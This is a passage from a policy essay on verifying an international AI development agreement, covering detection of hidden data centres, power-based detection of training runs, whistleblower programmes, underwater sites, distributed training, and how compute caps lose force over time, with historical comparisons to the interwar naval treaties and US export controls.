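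More efficient chips make power use a weaker sign of a hidden site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the computing capacity that needs 14 MW today would need a little over 3 MW in five years. This helps a cheating state only if it can get new chips, because those hidden before the agreement would not become more efficient. The MIRI draft's ban on research into faster AI chips would also help keep hidden sites detectable.

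### Construction and money

Nobody could build one of the largest data centres discreetly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers about two years and costs $32 billion, including the computers. Outsiders can watch such work by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends this as an independent check because analysts can't rely on permits and company publications alone.

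The images still need interpretation. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* describes a planned 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that was due in the second half of 2026. In early April, satellite images showed six cleared plots, only one of which had signs of development. The analytics firm SynMax thought the first building would realistically be ready in 2027. The companies behind the projects said to be late denied the delays. Outsiders and owners can disagree about progress at a publicly known building site in Texas, so they will probably disagree more about a hall in a closed military area.

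A smaller programme can move into an existing building, but it still has to obtain chips. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million at the 2025 price, a large order for a university but a small one for a cloud company or a defence ministry. Manufacturers, dealers and banks each see part of the transaction. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify most of the other owners, leaving about a million chips unexplained, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

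The limit is useful but assumes too much in the inspectors' favour. They can know who owns the chips without knowing where the chips are. An owner that cooperates with its government can report chips in one place and keep them in another, so someone has to visit the building and count them.

### Staff and whistleblowers

The people running a secret programme have to trust everyone who works on it. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills that matter for frontier AI. Intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them and notice if several dozen stopped publishing and moved to the same town. A new company or a legal military project might produce the same pattern, so it would only be a reason to look more closely.

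Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He models the rewards on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that runs a secret AI programme won't pay a fine that can be shared with informants, so other states would have to fund the rewards. They would also have to offer asylum to informants and their families, since the government running the programme could otherwise punish them.

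Scher also proposes that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. The director of the CIA set a precedent in 1973 by ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A cheating leader could make such a declaration without meaning it, but it would still give officials who learn of a secret programme a reason to doubt their orders.

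Interviews with staff could also reveal a secret programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. The value of interviews depends on how well people lie, and scientists have not yet established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all their personnel.

AI is making it harder to detect a secret programme through the people who work on it. If AI systems do most of the research, a programme needs fewer people who might talk, and the systems are much harder to detect than human researchers. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. That helps inspectors at declared laboratories, but not at sites they don't know about.

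Small-scale research may leave little trace. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could find all such small clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state trying to advance frontier AI in secret eventually needs a site big enough to notice.

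### Data leaves little to find

Stored data would reveal almost nothing about a secret programme because it takes up so little space. At about four bytes per token, a text corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up some 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, and a model's weights may fit on one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to monitor compute instead. Collecting text from the web creates traffic, but search engines constantly create similar traffic, and a state could finish collecting before it signs an agreement.

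Copying a rival's model by distillation through its public service leaves more evidence, because it takes a very large number of queries and the provider keeps records of accounts, payments and use. The provider can search these records for systematic questioning, although a large business customer may also send millions of similar requests. Anthropic has complained that distillation has helped Chinese laboratories catch up, which suggests that such records don't reliably stop it. The records also don't show where the copied model will run. If the rival's model has open weights, the programme can run it on its own chips, and no provider sees the queries.

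Stealing the weights would save even more work, and any signs would again appear at the victim's end. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), given to a US congressional commission, argued that China's motives for theft were growing. The best models had begun to give an advantage in cyber operations, and Anthropic had not let outsiders test its Mythos model, so China could only find out what Mythos could do by stealing it. An AI agreement might strengthen the motive for theft, because a stolen model would be worth more to a programme short of chips.

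Generating data for reinforcement learning is mostly inference, so a data centre that does this work looks much like one that answers customers' questions.

### Forbidden work at declared sites

In the Iranian case, Acton expected inspectors to catch misuse of a declared plant quickly. Inspectors at a declared data centre have a harder task, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, and the owner doesn't want outsiders to read its code.

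A power meter might get around this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that relies on the fact that training proceeds in steps. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Serving customers produces no such steady rhythm. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. When the operator did try to hide it, the method detected at least 87% of runs over a day, with a 0.1% false alarm rate. In small training tests, the most effective way of hiding required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

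All the power data came from a model, so the method still needs testing in a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm. The meter detects only one way of organising the work, and would probably miss the inference that makes up much of the computing in reinforcement learning.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when inspectors run many tests. If they applied the one-day test to 1,000 data centres every day, a rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. Each would require some follow-up, such as a request for records or a visit to a data centre that holds trade secrets.

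### Six layers of verification

Since every method has gaps, inspectors would use several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a system for confidentially overseeing work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. Inspectors would have to check that developers report their models and outputs truthfully, that the reported models and code have the required properties, that the reports account for all use of known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of evidence.

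| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | A jointly vetted device reads the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers repeat some of the reported work | Unsolved technical problems, separate trusted computers probably needed |
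| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and for a reward | Depends on the number and loyalty of those involved |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Others can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weak points. The three layers based on people could start with little preparation. A state will probably be able to circumvent the three technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

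Some of that engineering has begun. Amodo is building a pilot system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack verification equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including the failures.

Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of exposing a violation within two years, independently of the others. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or 12%, so the chance of discovery is 88%. But inspectors can't attach a tap or a meter to chips they don't know about. If only the three layers based on people work against a hidden site, the chance of discovery drops to 66%.

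Even that figure assumes that the three layers succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful here. A government that is good at watching its own staff will use the same security service to catch whistleblowers, prepare people for interviews and find foreign spies. If the three layers always succeeded or failed together, three would be no better than one, and the chance would stay at 30%.

### How the risk of discovery accumulates

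A programme that runs for years has to avoid discovery the whole time. If the risk at any moment is constant,

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−detection rate × years).

A detection rate of 0.5 a year means a 39% chance of discovery in the first year and 63% within two years. The three independent layers in the example together give roughly this rate, as would a staff of 500 if each person had a one in a thousand chance per year of exposing the programme.

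| Detection rate per year | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 33% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% | 92% | 99% |

Slow programmes are therefore more likely to be discovered before they finish. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb implied that 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents would take seven or eight years to make the progress the leader makes in one. At a detection rate of 0.5 per year, the programme would have a 2–3% chance of staying hidden that long. A programme that already has everything in place and needs only a month for a training run would have a 96% chance of finishing it undiscovered.

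If AI systems replaced nine tenths of the 500 staff, the detection rate from whistleblowing would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 a year, and the seven-year programme would have about a 70% chance of staying secret. Automation would probably also shorten the programme, which would further reduce the risk of detection.

In practice the rate would vary. It would be higher while chips are arriving and new people are joining, and perhaps lower once the programme becomes routine. Uncertainty about the rate matters even more over long periods. Suppose inspectors think that a rival's rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.95. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives a 99% chance of discovery within ten years, but the actual chance is only 70%, because a state that is good at keeping secrets remains good at it. After several years without a discovery, inspectors should also think it more likely that the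 rival, if it is cheating at all, is good at keeping secrets.

### Underwater data centres

The sea looks like an obvious place to hide a data centre, since it provides free cooling and blocks the view from above. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could carry out a training run there with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

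Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Microsoft kept a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, probably because the capsule held dry nitrogen and no people. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan. A cluster with 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, hundreds of times as much as the 240 kW Orkney capsule. But existing submarine cables can carry that much power, and cooling would be easy.

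Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a large cluster underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land fix many such faults by unplugging a connector, cleaning it or replacing a part, but current underwater capsules have to come to the surface for repairs. The nitrogen that protects the servers doesn't prevent failures in the optical links between them. The operator could install a lot of spare equipment, but that would be very expensive.

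Once such a cluster was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most coastal waters, the sea would dilute the heat until the warming at the surface was smaller than natural variation. Transformers hum at a steady pitch, which underwater microphones could pick up from perhaps 5 to 20 km away. The microphones would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so inspectors would still need sonar images to confirm the source.

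Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables needed. Few shipyards can build suitable pressure hulls. Satellites can monitor these yards and ships, including ships that turn off their tracking signals. Satellites would also have repeated chances to detect maintenance vessels. However, work completed before an agreement took effect might pass as ordinary commercial activity.

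Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide chips underground or in ordinary industrial buildings than underwater, because technicians could reach them there and deliveries would attract little attention. Underwater sites therefore add little to the problem. The small number of specialised ships and shipyards helps inspectors find only underwater sites, not the more likely ones.

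### Remedies for scattered training

Training spread over many small sites is harder to detect by size than training in one place, though it costs more. The MIRI draft already made it illegal, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) conceded that the original definition of a registrable cluster made the ban hard to enforce. An owner whose chips stayed below the registration threshold could deny wrongdoing if inspectors found them.

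MIRI's main remedy is to add a memory threshold, so that a cluster must be registered if it exceeds either the computing capacity or the memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this almost doubles the cost of secret training with unregistered hardware and forces a cheating state to use five times as many sites. Each additional site needs equipment and visits from technicians, so more people could report the secret training.

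The new line also makes violations easier to prove, because inspectors who find an unregistered cluster above it don't have to show what the chips were computing. But it also requires more innocent owners to register. Nvidia's H200 computes about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an owner of H200s now reaches the line with ten chips instead of 17. Both limits will need regular revision as hardware changes.

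Such a limit could not be enforced with sensors from outside, because sixteen H100s use about 22 kW, far too little to stand out among ordinary businesses. Enforcement depends instead on the registry and on finding as many chips as possible when the agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying less on searches for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to hold up better than searches as the compute needed for a violation falls.

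Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could carry out challenge inspections, at random or at suspected sites, to find chips that the first inventory missed. Evidence from one site might lead inspectors to others. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever requested one. A state may hesitate to accuse another publicly if it might be wrong or would have to reveal its sources. Random inspections partly avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

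The draft also protects and rewards people who report hidden clusters, but it gives the treaty's technical body no intelligence service of its own. Scher and colleagues consider one unnecessary because governments that fear superintelligence will already be watching each other. That is plausible for the United States and China, but smaller members would depend on what those two choose to share.

MIRI judges that scattered training is highly unlikely to stay secret against all these measures together. The judgment seems reasonable for a large operation that lasts for years, but it is less certain for a small one. MIRI had published only a summary of its simulations, which extrapolate from smaller experiments.

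### Deciding how much doubt to accept

Inspectors can never prove that a country has no hidden programme, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the nuclear test ban talks as an example. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections would have given more certainty, but they would also have given inspectors opportunities to spy.

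Neither number came from a technical calculation. Each government had judged how much uncertainty it could accept and how much access it could tolerate. They also disagreed on other points, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

The same choice arises with every figure above. An engineer can calculate how many false alarms a power meter will produce, but not how many visits to its data centres China should allow in response, or whether a 63% chance of discovering a secret programme within two years is good enough. A government that wants to deter a rival might accept 63%, because the rival would probably lose its investment and face punishment. Another government might find even 95% too low if it believes one secret superintelligence could end human control.

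Opponents of an agreement can exploit uncertainty about how easily a state could cheat. In the nuclear test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, and opponents tended to assume the conditions that made it look easiest. Daley expects similar arguments about AI. Underwater data centres would suit such arguments because they are technically possible and sound alarming, even though there are easier hiding places on land.

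More monitoring doesn't necessarily settle whether a state is complying. Inspectors checking that a training run stayed under a limit may also learn how many chips the state has, how it connects them and which sites do military work. A government that fears such spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt and gives its rivals a reason to demand more. Daley therefore wants equipment that reveals whether a state has complied and as little else as possible, and that lets the state check what the inspectors have recorded. He admits that nobody has shown that this works against a determined government.

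He also recommends joint technical tests before governments commit to fixed positions. Scientists from different countries spent two decades testing the methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that begin before there is a treaty, with unofficial exercises if necessary. The tests would have to measure how soon an alarm comes as well as how often it is right, because a warning that arrives after a state has trained and copied a model is too late.

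## Creep-out: how limits lose force while everyone stays a member

Even if inspectors find every hidden chip, the limit they enforce may come to restrict very little. In the Iranian case, creep-out was a government's deliberate erosion of limits, either by exploiting loose wording, as Gambill feared, or by openly exceeding one limit after another, as Samore described. A limit on AI can also lose force without anyone trying to weaken it, because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. This drift needs different remedies from deliberate erosion, although a state that wants to erode a limit can pass off its actions as drift.

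### How a fixed cap loosens by itself

Analysts measure the drift with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If the gain grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

effective compute = FLOP × g^t.

If training runs are capped at 10^24 FLOP and algorithms improve threefold a year, the effective compute allowed under the cap grows while inspectors report full compliance. It reaches ten times the original level after log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years and a hundred times after 4.2 years, when a legal run matches a 10^26 FLOP run that used the first year's algorithms. If algorithms improve by only 50% a year, the tenfold gain takes log 10 ÷ log 1.5 = 5.7 years.

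The result depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. Scher and colleagues take their threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, apparently from the same study. This widely used figure therefore rests largely on one study, which covers only pretraining and ends in 2023.

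Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the smallest training compute that had so far reached each level on an index of benchmark scores. This minimum fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the levels, and his overall guess is 20-fold.

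| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time until a fixed cap permits ten times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 2.3 years (15 months–4 years) |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 (2–50) | 1 year (7 months–3.3 years) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 20 (2–200) | 9 months (5 months–3.3 years) |

Scher's method is fragile. Its estimates for individual score levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and a reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as proof that the method is unreliable. But the same reader's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Critics and defenders of these estimates mostly agree that threefold a year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

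Under a cap, it matters how fast developers can go beyond existing models as well as how fast they can catch up with them. Catching up is fast partly because of distillation, which, as Epoch AI points out, lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with fewer resources but doesn't take a model beyond them. The MIRI draft would leave stronger models from before the agreement in use. If states adopted it, the capabilities of legal new models would probably rise quickly until they matched those older models, and more slowly afterwards.

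The cap itself might also slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If progress in algorithms comes largely from scaling up, capping the scale would stop much of that progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this, as it found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

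This is the best argument for a simple fixed cap, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. It also leaves out post-training, and much of the recent progress may have come from better data, which a compute cap doesn't restrict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimates how much capability rises each year at a fixed training budget. Its estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, a 16-fold range, so negotiators could cite published evidence for very different rates of drift.

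### What a cap on pretraining misses

Negotiators writing a treaty in 2022 would probably have capped pretraining, because almost all the compute went there. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. A pretraining cap would have done little to stop the gains that followed. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

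The MIRI draft avoids this mistake by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. But it sets its limits per run, and its training rules don't add up successive runs on the same weights. A developer could put one existing model through a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP, each too small to need permission. The total would be about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the ceiling for modifying existing models. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 declared H100s could do this in twelve days. Inspectors would surely treat this as a single run, but the developer's lawyers would dispute that. A simple remedy is to add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a model's original training compute, as a California law of September 2025 does.

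Data that a model generates is harder to account for. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 FLOP having a permitted model attempt practice problems, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model on them with 10^24 FLOP. Only the second step adjusts weights, so only its 10^24 FLOP clearly counts towards the cap. Distillation has the same effect, because the count for the small model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Under the draft, inspectors see the training data in advance and could ask where it came from, but the cap they enforce doesn't include the compute used to produce it.

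The cap does not cover inference. The draft exempts methods that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompts, and it sets no limit on how long a model may compute before it answers. Longer computation is also quickly becoming more affordable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest just after a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to less than fivefold a year after two years.

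These prices are weaker evidence of drift than they appear. They also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete, and a reader of the article objected that investors are covering the companies' losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the contribution of algorithms and estimates it at about threefold a year. That is the relevant figure for a state with a fixed stock of chips, which could still get about three times as much work out of them each year as the year before, without training a large model.

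A register of chips can also become a less accurate measure of capacity over time. Epoch AI reported in November 2026, in *Our latest work*, that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on a chip's memory and connections as well as its speed. H100-equivalents measure only speed, so a state could replace old chips with new ones worth the same number of H100-equivalents and gain inference capacity without changing the total on its register.

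### The logic of small steps

Deliberate erosion, usually called salami tactics, requires someone who wants more than the limit allows. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s that he had cut off his rivals like slices of salami. The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, describing an intrusion that starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then grows gradually.

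Creep-out works because a deterrent threat is passive. As the lecture notes *Credible Commitments* put it, the defender sets up a trip wire and waits. The challenger then takes a step that is easier to tolerate than to punish, such as a training run 5% over the cap. The defender has to start a quarrel or let the matter go, and letting it go is sensible if no further steps follow. But the tolerated step becomes the baseline for the next one, and the defender's threat becomes a little less believable. War on the Rocks quotes Schelling's description of the result, a commitment that appears "porous and infirm".

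Suppose a government considers punishing a violation as bad as living with a rival whose largest training run is five times the cap. The rival's largest run starts at the cap and grows by 20% every year, so after nine years it is slightly more than five times the cap. If the government compares each run with last year's, it sees only a 20% increase and never responds. If it compares each run with the original cap, it responds in the ninth year. If it expects the growth to continue, it should respond to the first violation, when stopping the rival is most valuable.

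With AI, though, a state gains little by exceeding a cap on FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 20% overrun gives it only as much as two months of algorithmic progress. A state that wants the cap to lose force does better to obey it and stop anyone from lowering it. Under the MIRI draft, one veto from the United States or China is enough. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments accept it. Either could object that the evidence of faster progress is inconclusive and, given the estimates above, it would be right.

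The draft leaves room for other small steps:

- **Definitions.** Research on medicine, scientific discovery or industrial automation stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. A model that reads the biological literature, plans experiments and writes the software to analyse them is a medical application, and also a fairly general one.
- **Exemptions.** The technical body may allow runs above the cap for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars. Each exemption is a precedent for the next application.
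- **Late reports.** A chip register that arrives ten days late is a clerical matter, and it is hard to say at what delay it stops being one.

Enforcement is weakest against these steps. Challenge inspections and formal findings of a violation require both the United States and China to agree, so either can block a finding against itself. The other would then have to act alone, with trade restrictions or, in an extreme case, force. Neither is a proportionate response to a register filed late. Gambill criticized the Iran deal's all-or-nothing sanctions for the same reason.

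Creep-out fails when the other side adds up the small steps. An agreement can require this by keeping a running total of overruns against the original limit and setting in advance the total that triggers a response. Small automatic penalties also help, because nobody has to decide each time whether a minor breach is worth a dispute. But a penalty firm enough to stop creep-out can also lead a member to withdraw. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that missed its target for 2008–2012 had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. Canada was heading for a large overrun and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

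The method also fails when a single step is too large. Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II* contrasts Russia's seizures of territory in 2008 and 2014, which the United States did not directly resist, with the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which the United States sent arms and aid for years. Similarly, a state can get a slightly larger training run past tired inspectors, but building a data centre for a million chips is a single, very visible step.

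### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is the closest historical case of both mechanisms at once. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They also limited battleships to 35,000 tons each, and cruisers to 10,000 tons each and 8-inch guns. The naval powers scrapped dozens of large ships to comply, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

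Members of the interwar naval treaties eroded the limits in several ways. The United States built two carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the 1922 Washington treaty allowed 33,000, and justified the excess with a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons of protection to existing ships. Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at 8,000 tons because the treaty didn't count carriers below 10,000. Italy understated the weight of its heavy cruisers, which the British discovered in August 1936 when the *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs. In the 1930s Japan also built four "light" cruisers with 6.1-inch guns that were designed to be replaceable with 8-inch guns, and replaced them once the treaties had expired.

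Meanwhile, engineers got more speed and armour out of each ton. More importantly, the treaties limited the tonnage of carriers but not the quality of their aircraft, which went from slow biplanes to fast monoplanes within about fifteen years. The battleships that the treaties restricted most carefully mattered much less in the Pacific war than the negotiators had expected. A cap on pretraining could likewise become less effective as the technology changes.

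Some of the changes were justified corrections. The London treaty of 1930 closed the loophole for small carriers while *Ryūjō* was still under construction, so Japan gained nothing from it. A 1936 treaty included an "escalator" clause that let members build bigger ships if outsiders did. Members used it in 1938 to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, after Japan had refused to say what it was building. This loosened the limit, but under a rule that all members had already accepted and in response to a real change.

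The system ended through formal withdrawal rather than creep-out. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. Years of small evasions had left it better prepared, most clearly with the convertible cruisers, but it wanted a larger fleet than even a generous reading of the limits would allow. Tonnage caps are also a weaker model for AI than this case suggests. Warships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, and navies didn't get three times as much out of each ton every year, as AI developers have with computing power.

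### The American reporting threshold

Since 2023, governments and companies have repeatedly changed their own AI limits. None of these limits was set by treaty, so none of the changes was strictly a creep-out, but they show how numerical limits change under pressure.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule on regular reports. By the time the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared a year later, the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 operations, so the order would have required companies to report them.

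One president set the 10^26 threshold and the next abolished it outright, rather than eroding it in small steps. Both acted lawfully, and no other country had a say. A treaty would be harder to undo, though a new government could still withdraw. Critics had good reasons to call the number arbitrary, but the revocation did not correct that, because it put no better trigger in its place.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold was already becoming looser as algorithms improved. If their efficiency triples each year, a training run of that size could achieve in January 2025 what would have taken almost four times as much compute in October 2023, and by December 2026 what would have taken about 30 times as much. California's 2025 law uses the same threshold. It requires a state agency to review the definition every year from 2027, but this is a modest safeguard because only the legislature can change the definition.

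### American limits on chip sales to China

The export controls on AI chips have changed more often, and in both directions.

| Date | Change in American policy | Best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars chips that are both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips | H800: as fast as the H100, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits processing power regardless of the links | H20: 15% of the H100's speed, with faster memory |
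| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Only weaker chips |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Agrees to license the H200, in return for 25% | H200: as fast as the H100, with more and faster memory |

The first three rows show a regulator responding to a company that designs products to fall just below the limit. Nvidia slowed the links between chips but left the processor unchanged, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of the resulting H800s. The 2023 rule justifiably corrected a badly chosen measure. The April 2025 licence requirement was probably justified too, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic but has faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at inference. Inference had become much more important since 2023.

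The later changes were different because Washington reversed itself on the H20 in July 2025, in the middle of trade talks with Beijing, although nothing about the chip had changed since April. Within half a year the debate had moved on to the H200, which is almost seven times as fast. That looks like salami slicing, but the US government was loosening its own rule and China, the target of the limit, had never promised anything, so nobody could accuse the United States of a breach.

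The administration's defence was that America would keep its lead because the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. This makes sense if the purpose is to stay ahead of a rival. But a limit set relative to the frontier rises whenever the frontier advances. In an agreement meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, the same reasoning would justify raising the cap indefinitely.

### Companies' own safety commitments

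AI companies publish policies on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. They can revise these policies without anyone else's agreement, and they have. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. Each step is reasonable, but an outside observer would see the same sequence of a trivial breach, an honest report and a looser rule if the limits were eroding.

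Later revisions went further. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if the others carried on.

The longer test interval can be seen as a correction, since a careful test every six months may well reveal more than a hurried one every three. The other two changes responded to competition rather than to any technical error, and the companies may have been right that one party could not keep such a promise alone. A treaty differs mainly because it binds the competitors too. But it also needs someone other than the parties under the limit to judge whether a change is justified. Under the MIRI draft,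 the United States and China would be the main parties under the limit and would also judge every revision.

### Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

The direct remedy for drift is to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve. At threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and about 4 × 10^22 after three. The registration line for chips has to fall too, or unregistered chips will soon be enough for a forbidden run. It would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, less than one after three, and roughly one high-end gaming card after four. Scher and colleagues also conclude that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

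A falling cap also needs a suitable rate. If the schedule assumes threefold annual progress and actual progress is tenfold, legal effective compute still more than triples every year. If actual progress is only 50%, legal effective compute halves each year, and developers will lobby for exemptions. The best schedule might start at a cautious rate and let the technical body revise it. To keep one government from blocking this, the agreement could let the cap fall automatically unless both powers agree to stop it. Either power could then keep the cap falling, whereas under the MIRI draft a veto can block tightening and let the drift continue. Governments may refuse to sign an agreement that tightens by default, but it would be useful to learn that before signing.

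### Testing what models can do

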